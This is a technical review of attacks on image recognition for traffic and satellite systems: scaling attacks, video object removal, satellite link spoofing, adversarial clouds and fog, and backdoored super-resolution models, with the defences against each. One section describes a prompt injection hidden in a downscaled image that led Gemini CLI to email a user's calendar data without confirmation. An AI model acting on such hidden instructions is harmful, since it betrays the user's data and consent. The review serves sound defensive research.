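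In one experiment, the system shrank ImageNet photographs from 672 to 224 pixels a side. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label while keeping the perturbation below a fixed size. After 20,000 queries, an ordinary attack on the small image succeeded in 53% of cases. An attack that also exploited the resizing succeeded in 90%, and still in 67% with a median filter in place.

The median filter's strength depended on how far the attacker had to move each median. Replacing a sheep with a wolf takes large changes in brightness, so many neighbouring pixels have values between the old median and the new one, and the attacker has to change all of them. A perturbation moves the median by only a few brightness levels, so the attacker has to change far fewer pixels. The random filter did withstand the combined attack. Averaged over many random choices, it gives every pixel in the window equal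 weight, as area scaling does, so the attacker gains no advantage by targeting particular pixels.

The results weaken the 2020 paper's claim that its filters prevent all possible variants of the attack, although the median filter did remove most of the attack's advantage. They give operators better reason to use scaling that weights all pixels equally than to repair a method that doesn't. Such scaling fixes only the resizing weakness, and the recogniser remains vulnerable to ordinary perturbations.

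Exploiting the resizing raised the success rate on Tencent's commercial service from 22% to 52% after 3,000 queries, which cost $1.18 per image. This test also used ordinary photographs. An outsider could not run thousands of queries on a closed traffic or intelligence system, so an attacker would need insider access or a good copy of the system to practise on.

### Detecting an attacked image

Area scaling blocks an attack without alerting the operator. Detection can reveal the attempt, and it can also screen image collections before training. Screening matters because *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) proposed using resizing to hide a backdoor's trigger in training images. The trigger appears only after the training software shrinks the images, so a person who inspects them at full size misses it.

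*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly and Flanery, 2024) reports a survey on a classifier whose training images contained scaling attacks. Participants seldom noticed the attacks, and even after learning about them, they could not reliably tell altered images from clean ones. Lohn is more optimistic about human detection and points out that a person who knows about the attack's pattern can find it by zooming in.

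Quiring, Müller and Rieck compared two kinds of automatic detector. Frequency detectors rely on the altered pixels lying on a regular grid. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating waves, turns that grid into bright peaks whose positions the defender can calculate exactly. Earlier detectors counted peaks anywhere, which causes false alarms because ordinary objects also contain regular patterns. In one harmless photograph, the peaks came from a car's radiator grille, which is a common object in traffic camera images.

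Spatial detectors work on the pixels themselves. One kind shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. Another repairs suspicious pixels with a median filter and measures how much this changes the image.

When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best frequency detector was 100% accurate on ImageNet photographs and the best spatial detector was 99.8% accurate. When the attack added only a small trigger in a corner, their accuracy fell to 90% and 76%, respectively. Most older detectors did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

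Attackers who knew about the frequency detectors could evade them by adding false peaks, which cut the best detector's accuracy from 100% to 62% while 99% of the attacks still worked. The researchers argue that spatial detectors resist such evasion by design, because anything that appears after shrinking must also appear when the software enlarges the image again. This seems right for whole pictures, but they left open whether an attacker could spread a small trigger over several parts of the image. They recommend using both kinds of detector together.

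The best detector raised no false alarms, but the test contained only about 290 clean photographs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 1%. At a rate of 1%, a road network that records 100,000 frames a day would have 1,000 false alarms.

### Hidden instructions for vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text as input and answer in text, so the hidden picture can be a written instruction to the model. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, attacking the AI service Genspark and several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, the Vertex AI Studio developer platform and Google Assistant on an Android phone.

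In the most serious case, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. Shrinking the image revealed an instruction to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant did so without asking the user because the default configuration of a connected service approved every action automatically. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image, not the smaller one that the model received.

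Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users the exact image the model receives. In its view, choosing the least vulnerable scaling method is too weak a defence. The 2020 results suggest that this judgement is too harsh, at least for attacks that depend on skipped pixels, but later work partly supports it.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of textured scenes, such as foliage and woven fabric, with text blended into them. They counted an attack as successful if a model did not report the text at 512×512 pixels but did report it once the picture was shrunk. Averaged over four commercial models, the attack succeeded for 58.75% of 300 pictures at 64×64 pixels, 17.68% at 128×128 and 5.60% at 336×336.

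Area scaling and a median filter made practically no difference, probably because this text lies in broad areas of light and dark rather than in a few heavily weighted pixels. Fine texture disguises these areas at full size, and averaging preserves them.

A consistency check worked better. It compared the text a model read in the large image with the text from nine smaller versions, and rejected images in which text appeared only after shrinking. This cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on a separate set of pictures. Against an attacker who had adapted to the check, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%. The check rejected none of the 110 clean pictures, but it needs ten readings per image.

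These pictures did little practical damage. AI agents that encountered them on web pages took the kind of action the attacker wanted in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the baseline. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports far higher success against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it used only 20 images and gives inconsistent figures (84.5% in the abstract, 87 to 91% in the results).

Newer models may avoid resizing attacks. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes models that force every image into a fixed square from those that adapt to each image's size and largely keep the scale of its content. Even with an adaptive model, the surrounding application may shrink an upload before the model receives it.

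### Traffic frames and satellite scenes

Researchers have tested these attacks almost entirely on ordinary photographs and generated pictures. The attacks' relevance to a traffic or satellite system therefore depends on whether the system shrinks its images, by how much, and with which method.

Self-driving cars can shrink road images a great deal before analysing them. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a sample recogniser from the chipmaker Nvidia that takes images of 200×66 pixels, while the recommended cameras deliver up to 1928×1208. Plain bilinear scaling from the largest size would read about 2% of the pixels. Trail of Bits suspects that small devices are especially exposed because they often require a fixed image size and have poor scaling methods. Roadside computers may fit that description, but nobody seems to have checked.

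The Hsinchu system is harder to attack this way. Shrinking a camera frame directly from 1755 to 1280 pixels would be a ratio of only 1.4, and plain bilinear scaling skips no pixels at ratios below 2. On the branch with super-resolution, the ratio rises to 5.5 because the enhancer first enlarges the frame fourfold. But the attacker doesn't control the enlarged pixels directly and would have to make the enhancer produce the right pattern, which is an attack on learned upscaling. The deblurring network would probably disturb the pattern as well. Xiao and colleagues note that filtering or cropping before the resize interferes with the attack, though an attacker who knows the exact operation can sometimes compensate.

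Tiling removes most of the danger for satellite scenes. If software cuts a scene into tiles of 640×640 pixels and the recogniser accepts that size, the scaling ratio is 1 and every pixel is used. Enlarging a tile is also safe in this respect, because upscaling methods typically use every pixel several times. Tiling does not give this protection if the software cuts large tiles and then shrinks them.

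Previews are more exposed. If a catalogue shrinks a scene from 20,480 pixels wide to 1,024, nearest-neighbour scaling uses only 1 pixel in 400. The attack can then deceive the analyst instead of the recogniser, because the recogniser examines the real tiles while the analyst looks at a preview that may show an occupied airfield as empty. An analyst who uploads a whole scene to a vision-language model faces the risk that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

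The attacker also has to alter the satellite image after it has been resampled to fit the map grid, because a pattern that depends on single pixels is unlikely to survive that step. Nobody can paint such a pattern on the ground with the necessary precision either. The attacker therefore needs access to the finished file, for instance at the seller's processing centre or an online marketplace. Someone with that access could also alter the picture openly, so a scaling attack is useful only if a person or program inspects the full-size version.

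Operators can check for exposure by listing every step that shrinks an image and comparing the scaling ratio with the kernel width. If the kernel is narrower than the ratio, the resizer skips some pixels. Switching to area scaling fixes this because it uses every pixel, but the recogniser then needs retesting, since it may have been trained on images shrunk with a different method.

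## Tampering with video frames and satellite data before recognition

Attackers who can reach the video or satellite data itself can change what the images show, and every later step then works correctly on a false scene. Unlike resizing attacks, this doesn't require hiding a second picture in a file.

### Removing pedestrians from junction video

In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from traffic-camera recordings of a road junction and measured whether the removal software was fast enough for live video. In the system they considered, a roadside computer detects people in the junction and a radio unit warns approaching cars. If the people are erased from the video before detection, the cars receive a message that the junction is clear.

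The study assumes that the attacker has broken into the roadside computer or can alter the video before it reaches the detector. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the operator uses, because the attack software uses its own to find pedestrians. For each pedestrian, the software finds the most recent earlier frame in which it detected nobody in that spot. It then copies the background from that frame over the pedestrian and blends the edges.

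Removing a person from live video is much easier when the camera is fixed. Each pixel always shows the same piece of road or pavement, so the attacker has a real picture of the background, often only seconds old and with nearly the same light and shadows. With a moving camera, the software would have to realign old frames or fill in the background with a generative network, which is usually too slow for live video. The method fails if a spot has not been empty since the attack began, for example because someone has been waiting there the whole time, and that person stays in the picture.

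The recordings came from a testbed for connected vehicles in Clemson, South Carolina. The team took one frame every two seconds from 28 daytime videos, which gave 191 frames, and made a smaller copy of each. At 1280×720 pixels, the attack reduced the YOLO26 detector's detections by 97.59%, and the detector missed every pedestrian in 94.48% of the attacked frames. The attack was less effective at 1920×1080 pixels, where the figures were 91.21% and 88.96%, partly because the detector found more people in the sharper frames and the attack had no clean background for some of them. With Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, detections fell by about 87%, and it missed every pedestrian in 71% to 75% of frames.

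The success rates leave out frames for which the attack had no clean background. The study also seems to have used the same detector to choose which people to erase and to check whether they were gone. If the detector missed someone in the original frame, the attack left that person in place, usually without lowering the score. A roadside system with a more sensitive detector might still have detected them. The results for Faster R-CNN probably understate the attack's success. It reported many pedestrians who weren't there, so the attack replaced empty pavement with empty pavement and the detector reported the same false pedestrians again.

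On average, the attack took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, depending on the detector and the frame size. Hasan and colleagues use 0.1 seconds as the longest acceptable delay for safety messages and call anything up to 0.2 seconds "near real time". The attack therefore handles about 6 to 14 frames per second, too few for a system that analyses 30. These timings also come from a powerful data-centre processor, and a typical roadside computer would be slower.

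Whole frames stayed very close to the originals, with a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM above 0.996. Inside the replaced patches, the PSNR was only about 15.6 dB with YOLO26. The patches covered well under 1% of the picture, so the whole-frame scores are a poor measure of how natural the result looks. The frames were also taken two seconds apart, which is too far apart to show whether the patches flicker when the video plays.

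Three ready-made forensic programs that look for signs of editing in still images were only 50% to 55% accurate at separating altered frames from real ones, where guessing gives 50%. Some reached an F1 score of 0.67, but labeling every frame as altered gives the same score on an even mix of real and altered frames. The programs may have struggled because each patch is a real photograph from the same camera. A detector trained on this kind of patching might do better, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, but it would not restore the missing pedestrian to the frame.

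To counter this attack, the operator needs either video that the camera signs before an intruder can reach it or a second sensor that the intruder doesn't control. A more robust recogniser doesn't help, and neither does running recognition without the enhancer, because the pedestrian is missing from every version of the frame.

### False data on the satellite link

Satellites send their images to the ground by radio, and the receiving station needs a way to verify that a signal comes from the satellite. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data, and authentication proves who sent it. Many Earth-observation satellites use neither. NASA leaves the link from its Terra and Aqua satellites open so that scientists can receive the data with their own antennas.

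*Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler et al., 2023) examines how an attacker could exploit such a link. The satellite's signal is weak by the time it reaches the ground, so a transmitter near the station can drown it out with a stronger signal in the same format, an attack called overshadowing. The station decodes the false data as if they came from the satellite and passes them on to its users.

The team's example was FIRMS, a NASA service that maps active fires and sends alerts to users in more than 160 countries. It finds fires partly from infrared readings by the Terra and Aqua satellites. In a laboratory, the researchers altered the infrared values in archived satellite data from the 2015 California fires, then ran the data through the same processing software that NASA uses. In one test the software reported fires that had never existed, and in another the real fires disappeared from the map.

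Adding a fire was harder than removing one. The software checks, for example, that a suspected fire is hotter than its surroundings and is not in water, so the attacker has to place the fake one carefully. To remove a fire, the attacker only has to smooth out the peaks in the infrared readings, which is simple enough to do while the satellite is sending data. The checks test whether a reported fire is plausible, so they don't reveal a missing one.

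The researchers showed that NASA's software would accept false data, but they transmitted nothing by radio and did not show that an attacker could overpower the signal at a real receiving dish. They left the test on a real dish to future work and estimated that the equipment would cost less than $1,000. The attacker would have to transmit at high power near the station, which makes the source easier to trace.

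Salkield and colleagues list the following satellites as examples of those with open or decryptable links:

| Operator | Satellites | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Terra, Aqua, Aura, CloudSat | Fires, water, air quality, clouds |
| NASA and US Geological Survey | Landsat 7, 8 and 9 (the sources only imply that the link is open) | Farming, geology, surveillance |
| NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency | NOAA-15, 18, 19, 20 and 21; Suomi-NPP; GOES-14 to 17 | Weather |
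| European agencies | Meteosat-8 to 11; Metop-A and B | Weather, infrared sensing |
| China | FengYun-1 to 4 series | Weather |
| South Korea | GK-2A (encrypted, but the keys leaked) | Weather |
| Russia, India, Japan | Meteor-M 1 and 2; Oceansat-2; MTSAT-1R and 2 | Weather, oceans |

These are civilian satellites, and most take images far too coarse to show a vehicle. The list includes none of the commercial satellites that provide 30 cm imagery, and some newer commercial satellites authenticate their links. The attack still matters for intelligence work because analysts also use coarse satellite data to follow events in conflict areas.

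Operators can't retrofit these satellites with authentication, so the satellites will remain vulnerable for as long as they operate. NOAA-21, launched in 2022, still has an open link. Later research has therefore concentrated on defences at the ground station. *Watch This Space* (2023) and *OrbID* (2025) both develop fingerprinting, in which software learns the small imperfections of a satellite's transmitter and rejects signals that lack them. The aim is to make an attack too expensive for most attackers, not impossible. *OrbID* puts the cost of overshadowing a satellite at about $2,000. It also warns that an attacker could fly a transmitter over the receiver on a drone, which would defeat checks that look for signals sent from the ground.

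Stations can also compare their recordings of the same satellite, as Salkield and colleagues suggest. Terra and Aqua have 168 receiving stations besides NASA's central archive, and an attacker would have to deceive each one separately. It is unclear whether NASA has changed its fire-monitoring software since the study.

### Scenes that a cloud detector discards

About two-thirds of the Earth's surface is under cloud at any moment, and a cloudy image is useless for finding vehicles. Screening out cloudy images determines which scenes the recogniser receives. If the screening happens on the ground, an operator can review rejected scenes. Some satellites screen on board to save transmission capacity, and a scene they wrongly reject never reaches the ground.

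CloudScout, a neural network for the European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 satellite, labels a whole scene "cloudy" or "not cloudy", and the satellite transmits only the scenes that are not cloudy. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Du, Law and colleagues rebuilt this detector from its published description and tried to make it reject clear scenes. They used images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite that records 13 bands of light, including infrared. The detector uses only three of these bands.

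The attacker, who knows the detector completely, would paint a pattern on the ground. An optimisation program chooses paints that make the pattern resemble cloud in the detector's three bands. The program can also match the visible colours of the surrounding land, so that a person is less likely to notice the pattern in an ordinary colour picture.

The team inserted patterns digitally into 400 clear scenes that they had not used to design them. Each scene covered about 100 square kilometres, and the pattern took up nearly 4% of it. The success rate here is the share of clear scenes that the detector judged cloudy:

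| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 0% |
| Any colours, including ones that no paint has | 97% |
| Mixtures of real paints | 88% |
| Colours close to single real paints | 81% |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 72% |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 63% |

Changing 4% of a scene can therefore make the detector reject the other 96% too, because it accepts or rejects the whole area at once. A single rejection would not look suspicious, because the rebuilt detector wrongly rejected about one clear scene in 40 in its original test, without any attack.

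The main obstacle is the pattern's size, 2 by 2 kilometres. When the team divided the same area among four smaller patterns, the success rate fell from 81% to between 13% and 38%. Du and colleagues point out that airports and solar farms can be larger than 4 square kilometres. But an army would have to paint an area that large without other satellites seeing it, and a desert site that appears cloudy on every pass would eventually attract attention.

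The best defence was to use more spectral bands. A detector that used all 13 bands classified only 4% of the attacked scenes as cloudy, though it was slightly less accurate in normal use. Two detectors twice as large that still used three bands failed on 62% and 75% of the scenes. It is probably hard for an attacker to imitate cloud in 13 bands at once with ordinary paint.

Nobody has tested the pattern with a real satellite. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on overhead images, distinguishes physical attacks, which alter the scene before the sensor records it, from digital attacks, which alter pixel values afterwards. Du's team designed a physical attack but tested it digitally. They simulated changes in position, rotation and lighting, but haze, dirt and weathered paint could still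 weaken the effect.

### Fog patterns and a cloud-removal defence

An attacker who can alter the image file can also add haze whose shape causes recognition errors, instead of using clouds to get the scene rejected. Haze is common in satellite images, so an analyst may not question it.

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, published such an attack in April 2026. They tested it on two collections of overhead images, UC Merced and NWPU-RESISC45, with classifiers that name the type of scene, such as "harbour" or "runway". The attacked image is a blend of a fog layer *F* and the original image *x*:

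$$x_{\text{attacked}} = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,x$$

In thick fog like this, if *F* has a brightness of 200, a roof of brightness 40 becomes 136 and a road of brightness 180 becomes 192, so the contrast between them shrinks from 140 to 56. The attack then makes the fog slightly thicker in some places and thinner in others, based on how the classifier responds. The fog's pattern matters more than its thickness, because most classifiers kept over 90% of their normal accuracy in random fog of the same density.

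When the attacker knew the classifier completely, the attack produced a wrong label for 96.8% of the UC Merced images and nearly 100% of the NWPU images. The rates were almost the same when the attacker chose the wrong label in advance. Fog computed on three known classifiers and tested on five others had a success rate of 51.6% on UC Merced and 83.7% on NWPU. The best rival method reached 50.6% and 76.3%, so fog was clearly better only on NWPU.

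Preprocessing that removes fine noise gives uneven protection. After smoothing, the fog still fooled one classifier on 68.3% of UC Merced images, compared with about 23% for two ordinary perturbation attacks. Like the text blended into textured scenes, the fog consists of broad light and dark areas. Strong JPEG compression worked much better on another classifier, reducing the fog attack's success from 96.6% to 30.1%, barely more than the 28.1% of the better ordinary attack. Compression thus removed most of the fog's effect, although the paper presents the result as evidence that the fog resists compression.

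"Physically-induced" in the title means that the pattern resembles fog. Nobody can arrange real fog in these shapes, so the attacker needs access to the file or the link. The study did not include cloud screening, which might reject such a hazy image before it reaches the classifier. Rejection would help an attacker who wants to hide a scene, but not one who wants a particular false label.

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, tested both an attack with artificial clouds and a defence against it. Their recogniser outlines the most conspicuous objects in a satellite image, such as aircraft or ships. Its F-measure, a score closely related to F1 and applied here to the outlined areas, was 0.905 on clear images and 0.825 under ordinary artificial cloud. It fell to 0.257 when the attack adjusted the cloud and the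 brightness of the image. The same images lowered the scores of three other recognisers by only 0.07 to 0.09.

The defence is a second network, DefenseNet, which removes the cloud before the image reaches the recogniser, so the operator doesn't have to retrain the recogniser. DefenseNet raised the score on attacked images from 0.257 to 0.823, almost the level for ordinary cloud, but it was trained on examples of this attack. Against five other kinds of perturbation, it raised scores from 0.13–0.29 to 0.33–0.72.

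DefenseNet also lowered the score on ordinary cloudy images that had not been attacked, from 0.825 to 0.775. A version built on an existing haze-removal network avoided this loss, scoring 0.832, and did better against all five other perturbations. It scored 0.818 on the cloud attack, about the same as DefenseNet.

Sun and colleagues computed their attacks against the recogniser alone. An attacker who knew about DefenseNet could target both networks together, as researchers did with the filters meant to stop resizing attacks. The study does not show how well the defence would work against such an attack. A cloud remover is also an enhancement model, so it can invent ground detail where the cloud was, and it gives an attacker one more network to tamper with.

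### Malicious parts inside a satellite

Besides the link and the image file, an attacker can insert false data through the satellite's own parts. Builders of small satellites buy many parts from outside suppliers, often without seeing the program code inside. Two studies from the University of New Mexico used NASA's simulator for small satellites to test what a malicious part could do. In both, the part falsified telemetry (the reports a satellite sends about its own condition) or sensor readings, not reconnaissance images.

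In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) built malicious parts that behaved normally during testing and became active later, for example once the satellite was in orbit. The parts sent telemetry to an unauthorised ground station, crashed the flight software and produced fake calibration reports. In the most elaborate version, two parts worked together through a file hidden from ground controllers. The study mentions images only as something such parts might also leak.

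In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) used a malicious component to impersonate a star tracker, a sensor that works out from the stars which way the satellite is pointing. The component switched off the real star tracker and sent invented readings in the right format and at the right times. The ground software displayed them as genuine, and its records contained no sign of the substitution. The attack worked because components on the satellite communicate over a shared message system that checks the format of a message but not its sender.

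False readings of this kind could still affect images indirectly, because ground software uses a satellite's orientation to place each picture on the map. A correctly recognised vehicle could then appear in the wrong location. Neither study tested this, or whether a malicious part could reach the camera's data. The researchers worked only in a simulator, and the attacker in *Silent Subversion* needs both access to a supplier and detailed knowledge of the satellite's message formats.

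A satellite's builder could require authentication for messages between components, or install software on board to detect unusual behaviour. Both take computing power, which small satellites lack. A ground station could also compare the reported orientation with the one expected from the satellite's orbit and other sensors. Authenticating the radio link or fingerprinting the transmitter would not help, because the satellite sends the false readings through its own radio.

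## Input perturbations and hidden triggers that act through enhancement models

An enhancer gives an attacker two more ways to interfere with the recogniser. The attacker can make a small change to the low-resolution image that the enhancer turns into a large error, or tamper with the enhancer's training so that it malfunctions only when the input contains a trigger. Researchers have tested both methods on ordinary photographs, but not on traffic-camera frames or satellite scenes.

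### How a faint perturbation grows

Enhancers make faint detail visible, which means strengthening small differences between neighbouring pixels. A simple sharpening filter has the same effect. Suppose the filter compares each pixel with the average of its left and right neighbours and adds twice the difference. If an attacker raises every pixel in an even row of 100s by 3, the filter outputs 103 everywhere and the error is still 3. If the attacker alternates between +3 and −3, the result is different:

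$$103,\ 97,\ 103,\ 97\ \longrightarrow\ 115,\ 85,\ 115,\ 85$$

The error has grown from 3 to 15. A trained enhancer performs many such operations in sequence, and an attacker with a copy of it can calculate which pattern it amplifies most. In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert M(y+\delta)-M(y)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

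The first expression is the distance between the enhanced versions of the attacked and original images. The condition limits the change in each pixel of the small image to at most ε. The recogniser *f* does not appear, so the attacker does not need to know anything about it.

Choi and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2019. It compares complete enhanced images at one enlargement factor, so it becomes slower and needs more memory as the output gets larger. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for newer enhancers that can enlarge an image by any factor. These enhancers treat a picture as a continuous surface. One network extracts features from the small image, and a second function uses them to calculate the colour at any requested position. The newer attack distorts the surface at a limited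 number of sampled positions. Because the surface is continuous, this also changes nearby positions and damages every enlargement.

On 100 photographs, the perturbed small images had a PSNR of 38.4 dB against the originals, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3 brightness levels. After an enhancer called LIIF enlarged them fourfold, the PSNR was 16.6 dB, a typical error of about 38 levels. The older attack reached 16.4 dB, so the new one was almost as strong. Even when LIIF made the images only 1% larger, the typical error rose to about 11 levels.

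Huang and colleagues then tested how the attack affects recognition. In normal use, super-resolution raised the share of house numbers that a text reader got right in Google Street View photographs by less than one percentage point, from 54.25% to 55.15%. When the attacked images went through the enhancer, the share dropped by about 30 percentage points, to 25.02%. Face detection fell from 77% to 20% in a similar test. The comparison leaves out attacked images that skipped the enhancer, so it is unclear how much of the fall the enhancer caused.

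The attacker needs write access to every image and, for the full effect, a complete copy of the enhancer. Perturbations computed on one enhancer did less damage when tested on another, giving a PSNR of 22 to 27 dB at fourfold enlargement, compared with 12 to 17 dB on the enhancer they were made for. Computing each perturbation took about five seconds for a photograph roughly 100 pixels wide, which is too slow for live video but acceptable for a stored satellite scene.

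The attack is also easy to see once the enhancer has run. In a survey, 60 people showed no clear preference between the original and perturbed small images, but they preferred the enlargement of the original in 84% of cases. An analyst looking at the enhanced image would probably notice something wrong, whereas an unattended plate reader would just return bad readings.

This attack ruins the picture but doesn't let the attacker choose what the recogniser will report. For more control, an attacker can optimise the perturbation over the enhancer and the program that follows it together. Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, describe an early attack of this type, which made a captioning program describe enlarged images wrongly. They consider it impractical because the attacker has to know both models completely.

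### Whether enhancement cleans perturbations away

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) proposed enhancement as a defence in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They argued that a perturbation moves an image outside the range of natural pictures, and that an enhancer trained on natural pictures moves it back. They put a denoising filter and a twofold super-resolution network in front of an unchanged recogniser.

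On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, one strong attack cut a recogniser's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%, and the defence restored it to 96%. The defence did much worse against an attack designed to transfer between models, restoring accuracy only to 31.7%. The researchers also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it, using a separate set of 1,000 photographs. The table shows the share of photographs that the recogniser labelled correctly.

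| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware of it | Defence, attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| One step, up to 2 brightness levels | 22.1% | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| One step, up to 10 levels | 23.1% | 70.1% | 36.0% |
| Many small steps, up to 16 levels | 10.1% | 90.1% | 30.7% |

The paper's figures contradict its conclusion that the defence works equally well whether or not the attacker knows the models. In another test, an attack designed to get past such defences lowered accuracy by only 8.9%, but this offers little reassurance because a real attacker can choose whichever method works best.

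Rajabi and colleagues found that perturbations still work after super-resolution. They studied privacy, so the "attackers" are people who post small photographs online and don't want companies to enlarge and identify them. The team shrank 300 ImageNet photographs to 56×56 pixels and used a small classifier of their own to compute perturbations of at most 8 brightness levels. After an enhancer enlarged the perturbed images fourfold, a much larger recogniser mislabelled 95.8% of them. It had labelled all 300 correctly when the team enlarged them without perturbations. With perturbations a third as strong, it still mislabelled 88.8%.

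The calculation used neither the enhancer nor the large recogniser. The enhancer still amplified the perturbation, from a typical error of about 8 levels in the small images to about 21 in the enlarged ones. A single fixed pattern, added to every photograph, fooled two large recognisers at least 91.8% of the time. An attacker with access to a video stream could use such a pattern and would not have to compute a new perturbation for each frame.

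The two studies reached opposite results largely because they used the enhancer differently. Mustafa and colleagues started with full-size images and perturbations tuned to the recogniser's normal input. Their enhancer doubled the image's width and height, so the perturbations reached the recogniser at a scale they weren't designed for. Much of the protection seems to come from this change of scale. Against the many-step attack, copying each pixel into a 2×2 block restored accuracy to 86.4%, compared with 89.7% for super-resolution without the denoising filter.

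Rajabi and colleagues perturbed the small image, which is the enhancer's only input. At fourfold enlargement, each altered pixel affects a block of at least sixteen pixels. A network trained to stay faithful to its input will probably preserve the pattern and may sharpen it, though the team says the exact reason is an open question. When they perturbed full-size photographs and then shrank them by averaging, the success rate was lower, between 28% and 78% depending on the enhancer and the strength of the perturbation, probably because averaging removed the finest parts of the pattern.

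Plate readers that enlarge small crops and systems that enhance 30 cm satellite tiles are much closer to the 2022 set-up, so their operators shouldn't count on the enhancer to remove perturbations.

Training the recogniser on perturbed images protected it only in part. In attacks by Rajabi and colleagues, weak perturbations fooled a recogniser trained this way on about 12% of full-size photographs, but on 22% to 27% after the photographs were shrunk and then enlarged by super-resolution. Stronger perturbations succeeded 48% to 52% of the time after super-resolution, and smoothing the enhancer's output lowered this rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

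### Enhancers with a hidden trigger

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, consider a malicious developer who hides a backdoor in an enhancer and publishes it for others to download. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\lVert M(y)-x\rVert_2\;+\;\lVert M(y+t)-x^{*}\rVert_2$$

Here *x* is the correct clean or sharp image, *t* is the trigger and *x*\* is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The first error is small if the enhancer works normally, and the second is small if it produces *x*\* in response to the trigger.

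In the simplest version, *x*\* is an unrelated picture of a bug. When the trigger was present, an infected copy of ESRGAN, a super-resolution model, reproduced this picture almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 0.997. On images without the trigger, it scored 0.873, slightly better than the untampered model's 0.865. However, people would soon notice this version of the attack, because the output would show a bug instead of, for example, a road junction.

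The version aimed at a recogniser is far less conspicuous. The attacker first computes a perturbation *u* that fools recognisers on almost any image, and then sets

$$x^{*}=x+u$$

When the trigger appears, the enhancer adds the perturbation *u* to its output, which still looks like a properly cleaned photograph. The recogniser is unchanged, but *u* makes it misread the image. The attacker doesn't need access to the operator's recogniser, because a perturbation computed on one recogniser often works on others. Jiang and colleagues tested this version only with denoisers, not with super-resolution.

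*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attacks super-resolution itself and assumes a weaker attacker, who can only add altered images to a public training set. In earlier attacks, the large image in a poisoned training pair was visibly wrong, so anyone who checked the data could remove it. *BadSR* changes the large image only slightly, but so that a neural network's internal response to it resembles its response to the attacker's target picture. An enhancer trained on such pairs learns to add features of the target picture when the input contains the trigger.

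Even so, the altered images had an average SSIM of only 0.69 against the originals. A person may overlook the changes, as the researchers argue, but a program would easily detect them by comparing the dataset with a trusted copy.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of enhancer | Denoising | Super-resolution |
| What the attacker controls beforehand | The entire training | 10% of the training images |
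| Classifier gives a wrong label | 72–86% (ImageNet) | 67–79% (CIFAR-10, very small photographs) |
| Detector makes an error | 68–87% (Pascal VOC; false objects added) | 62–70% (Pascal VOC; objects missed or misidentified) |
| Classifier accuracy lost without the trigger | At most 1.4 points | 1.4–4.3 points |
| Detector score lost without the trigger | At most 3.8 points | 1.4–2.1 points |

All these success rates are for untargeted attacks. Jiang and colleagues computed *u* on one recogniser and tested it on others, but all their detectors were versions of YOLOv3, so the attack may transfer less well to a different type of detector.

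Neither study reports how well a recogniser performs when images containing the trigger first pass through an enhancer with no backdoor. This omission matters most for BadSR, which computes its trigger by maximising the error of a substitute enhancer. Such a trigger is itself a perturbation of the kind described above, so it might cause some misreadings even without a backdoor.

Jiang and colleagues use one faint pattern as the trigger for all images. BadSR appears to compute a new one for each image, which takes about 71 seconds. These patterns cover the whole image and depend on exact pixel values, so an attacker can't paint one on a vehicle. The attacker instead needs access to the camera, the link or the file during operation. A visible square in a corner of the image also worked as a trigger for denoisers, but it made the backdoor easier to notice. In one model, SSIM on images without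 the trigger fell from 0.89 to about 0.74.

Some enhancers also take a second, sharper image as a guide to fine detail. *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides the trigger in this reference image and reports that the backdoor works in a range of settings. The attacker then needs access only to the reference, not to the live image. In a satellite system, the reference might be an older picture of the same site from an archive that may be less well protected than the incoming data.

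A backdoor isn't always worth the extra work, because an attacker who can already alter live images could use an ordinary perturbation instead. The attack that Duba-Sullivan and colleagues built into an enhancer's weights acts on ordinary inputs without a trigger.

### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Before installing an enhancer, an operator would normally run it on test images and compare the results with sharp references. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the test measures only the error on clean images, which the attacker has already made small. BadSR lowered PSNR on clean images by less than 0.2 dB.

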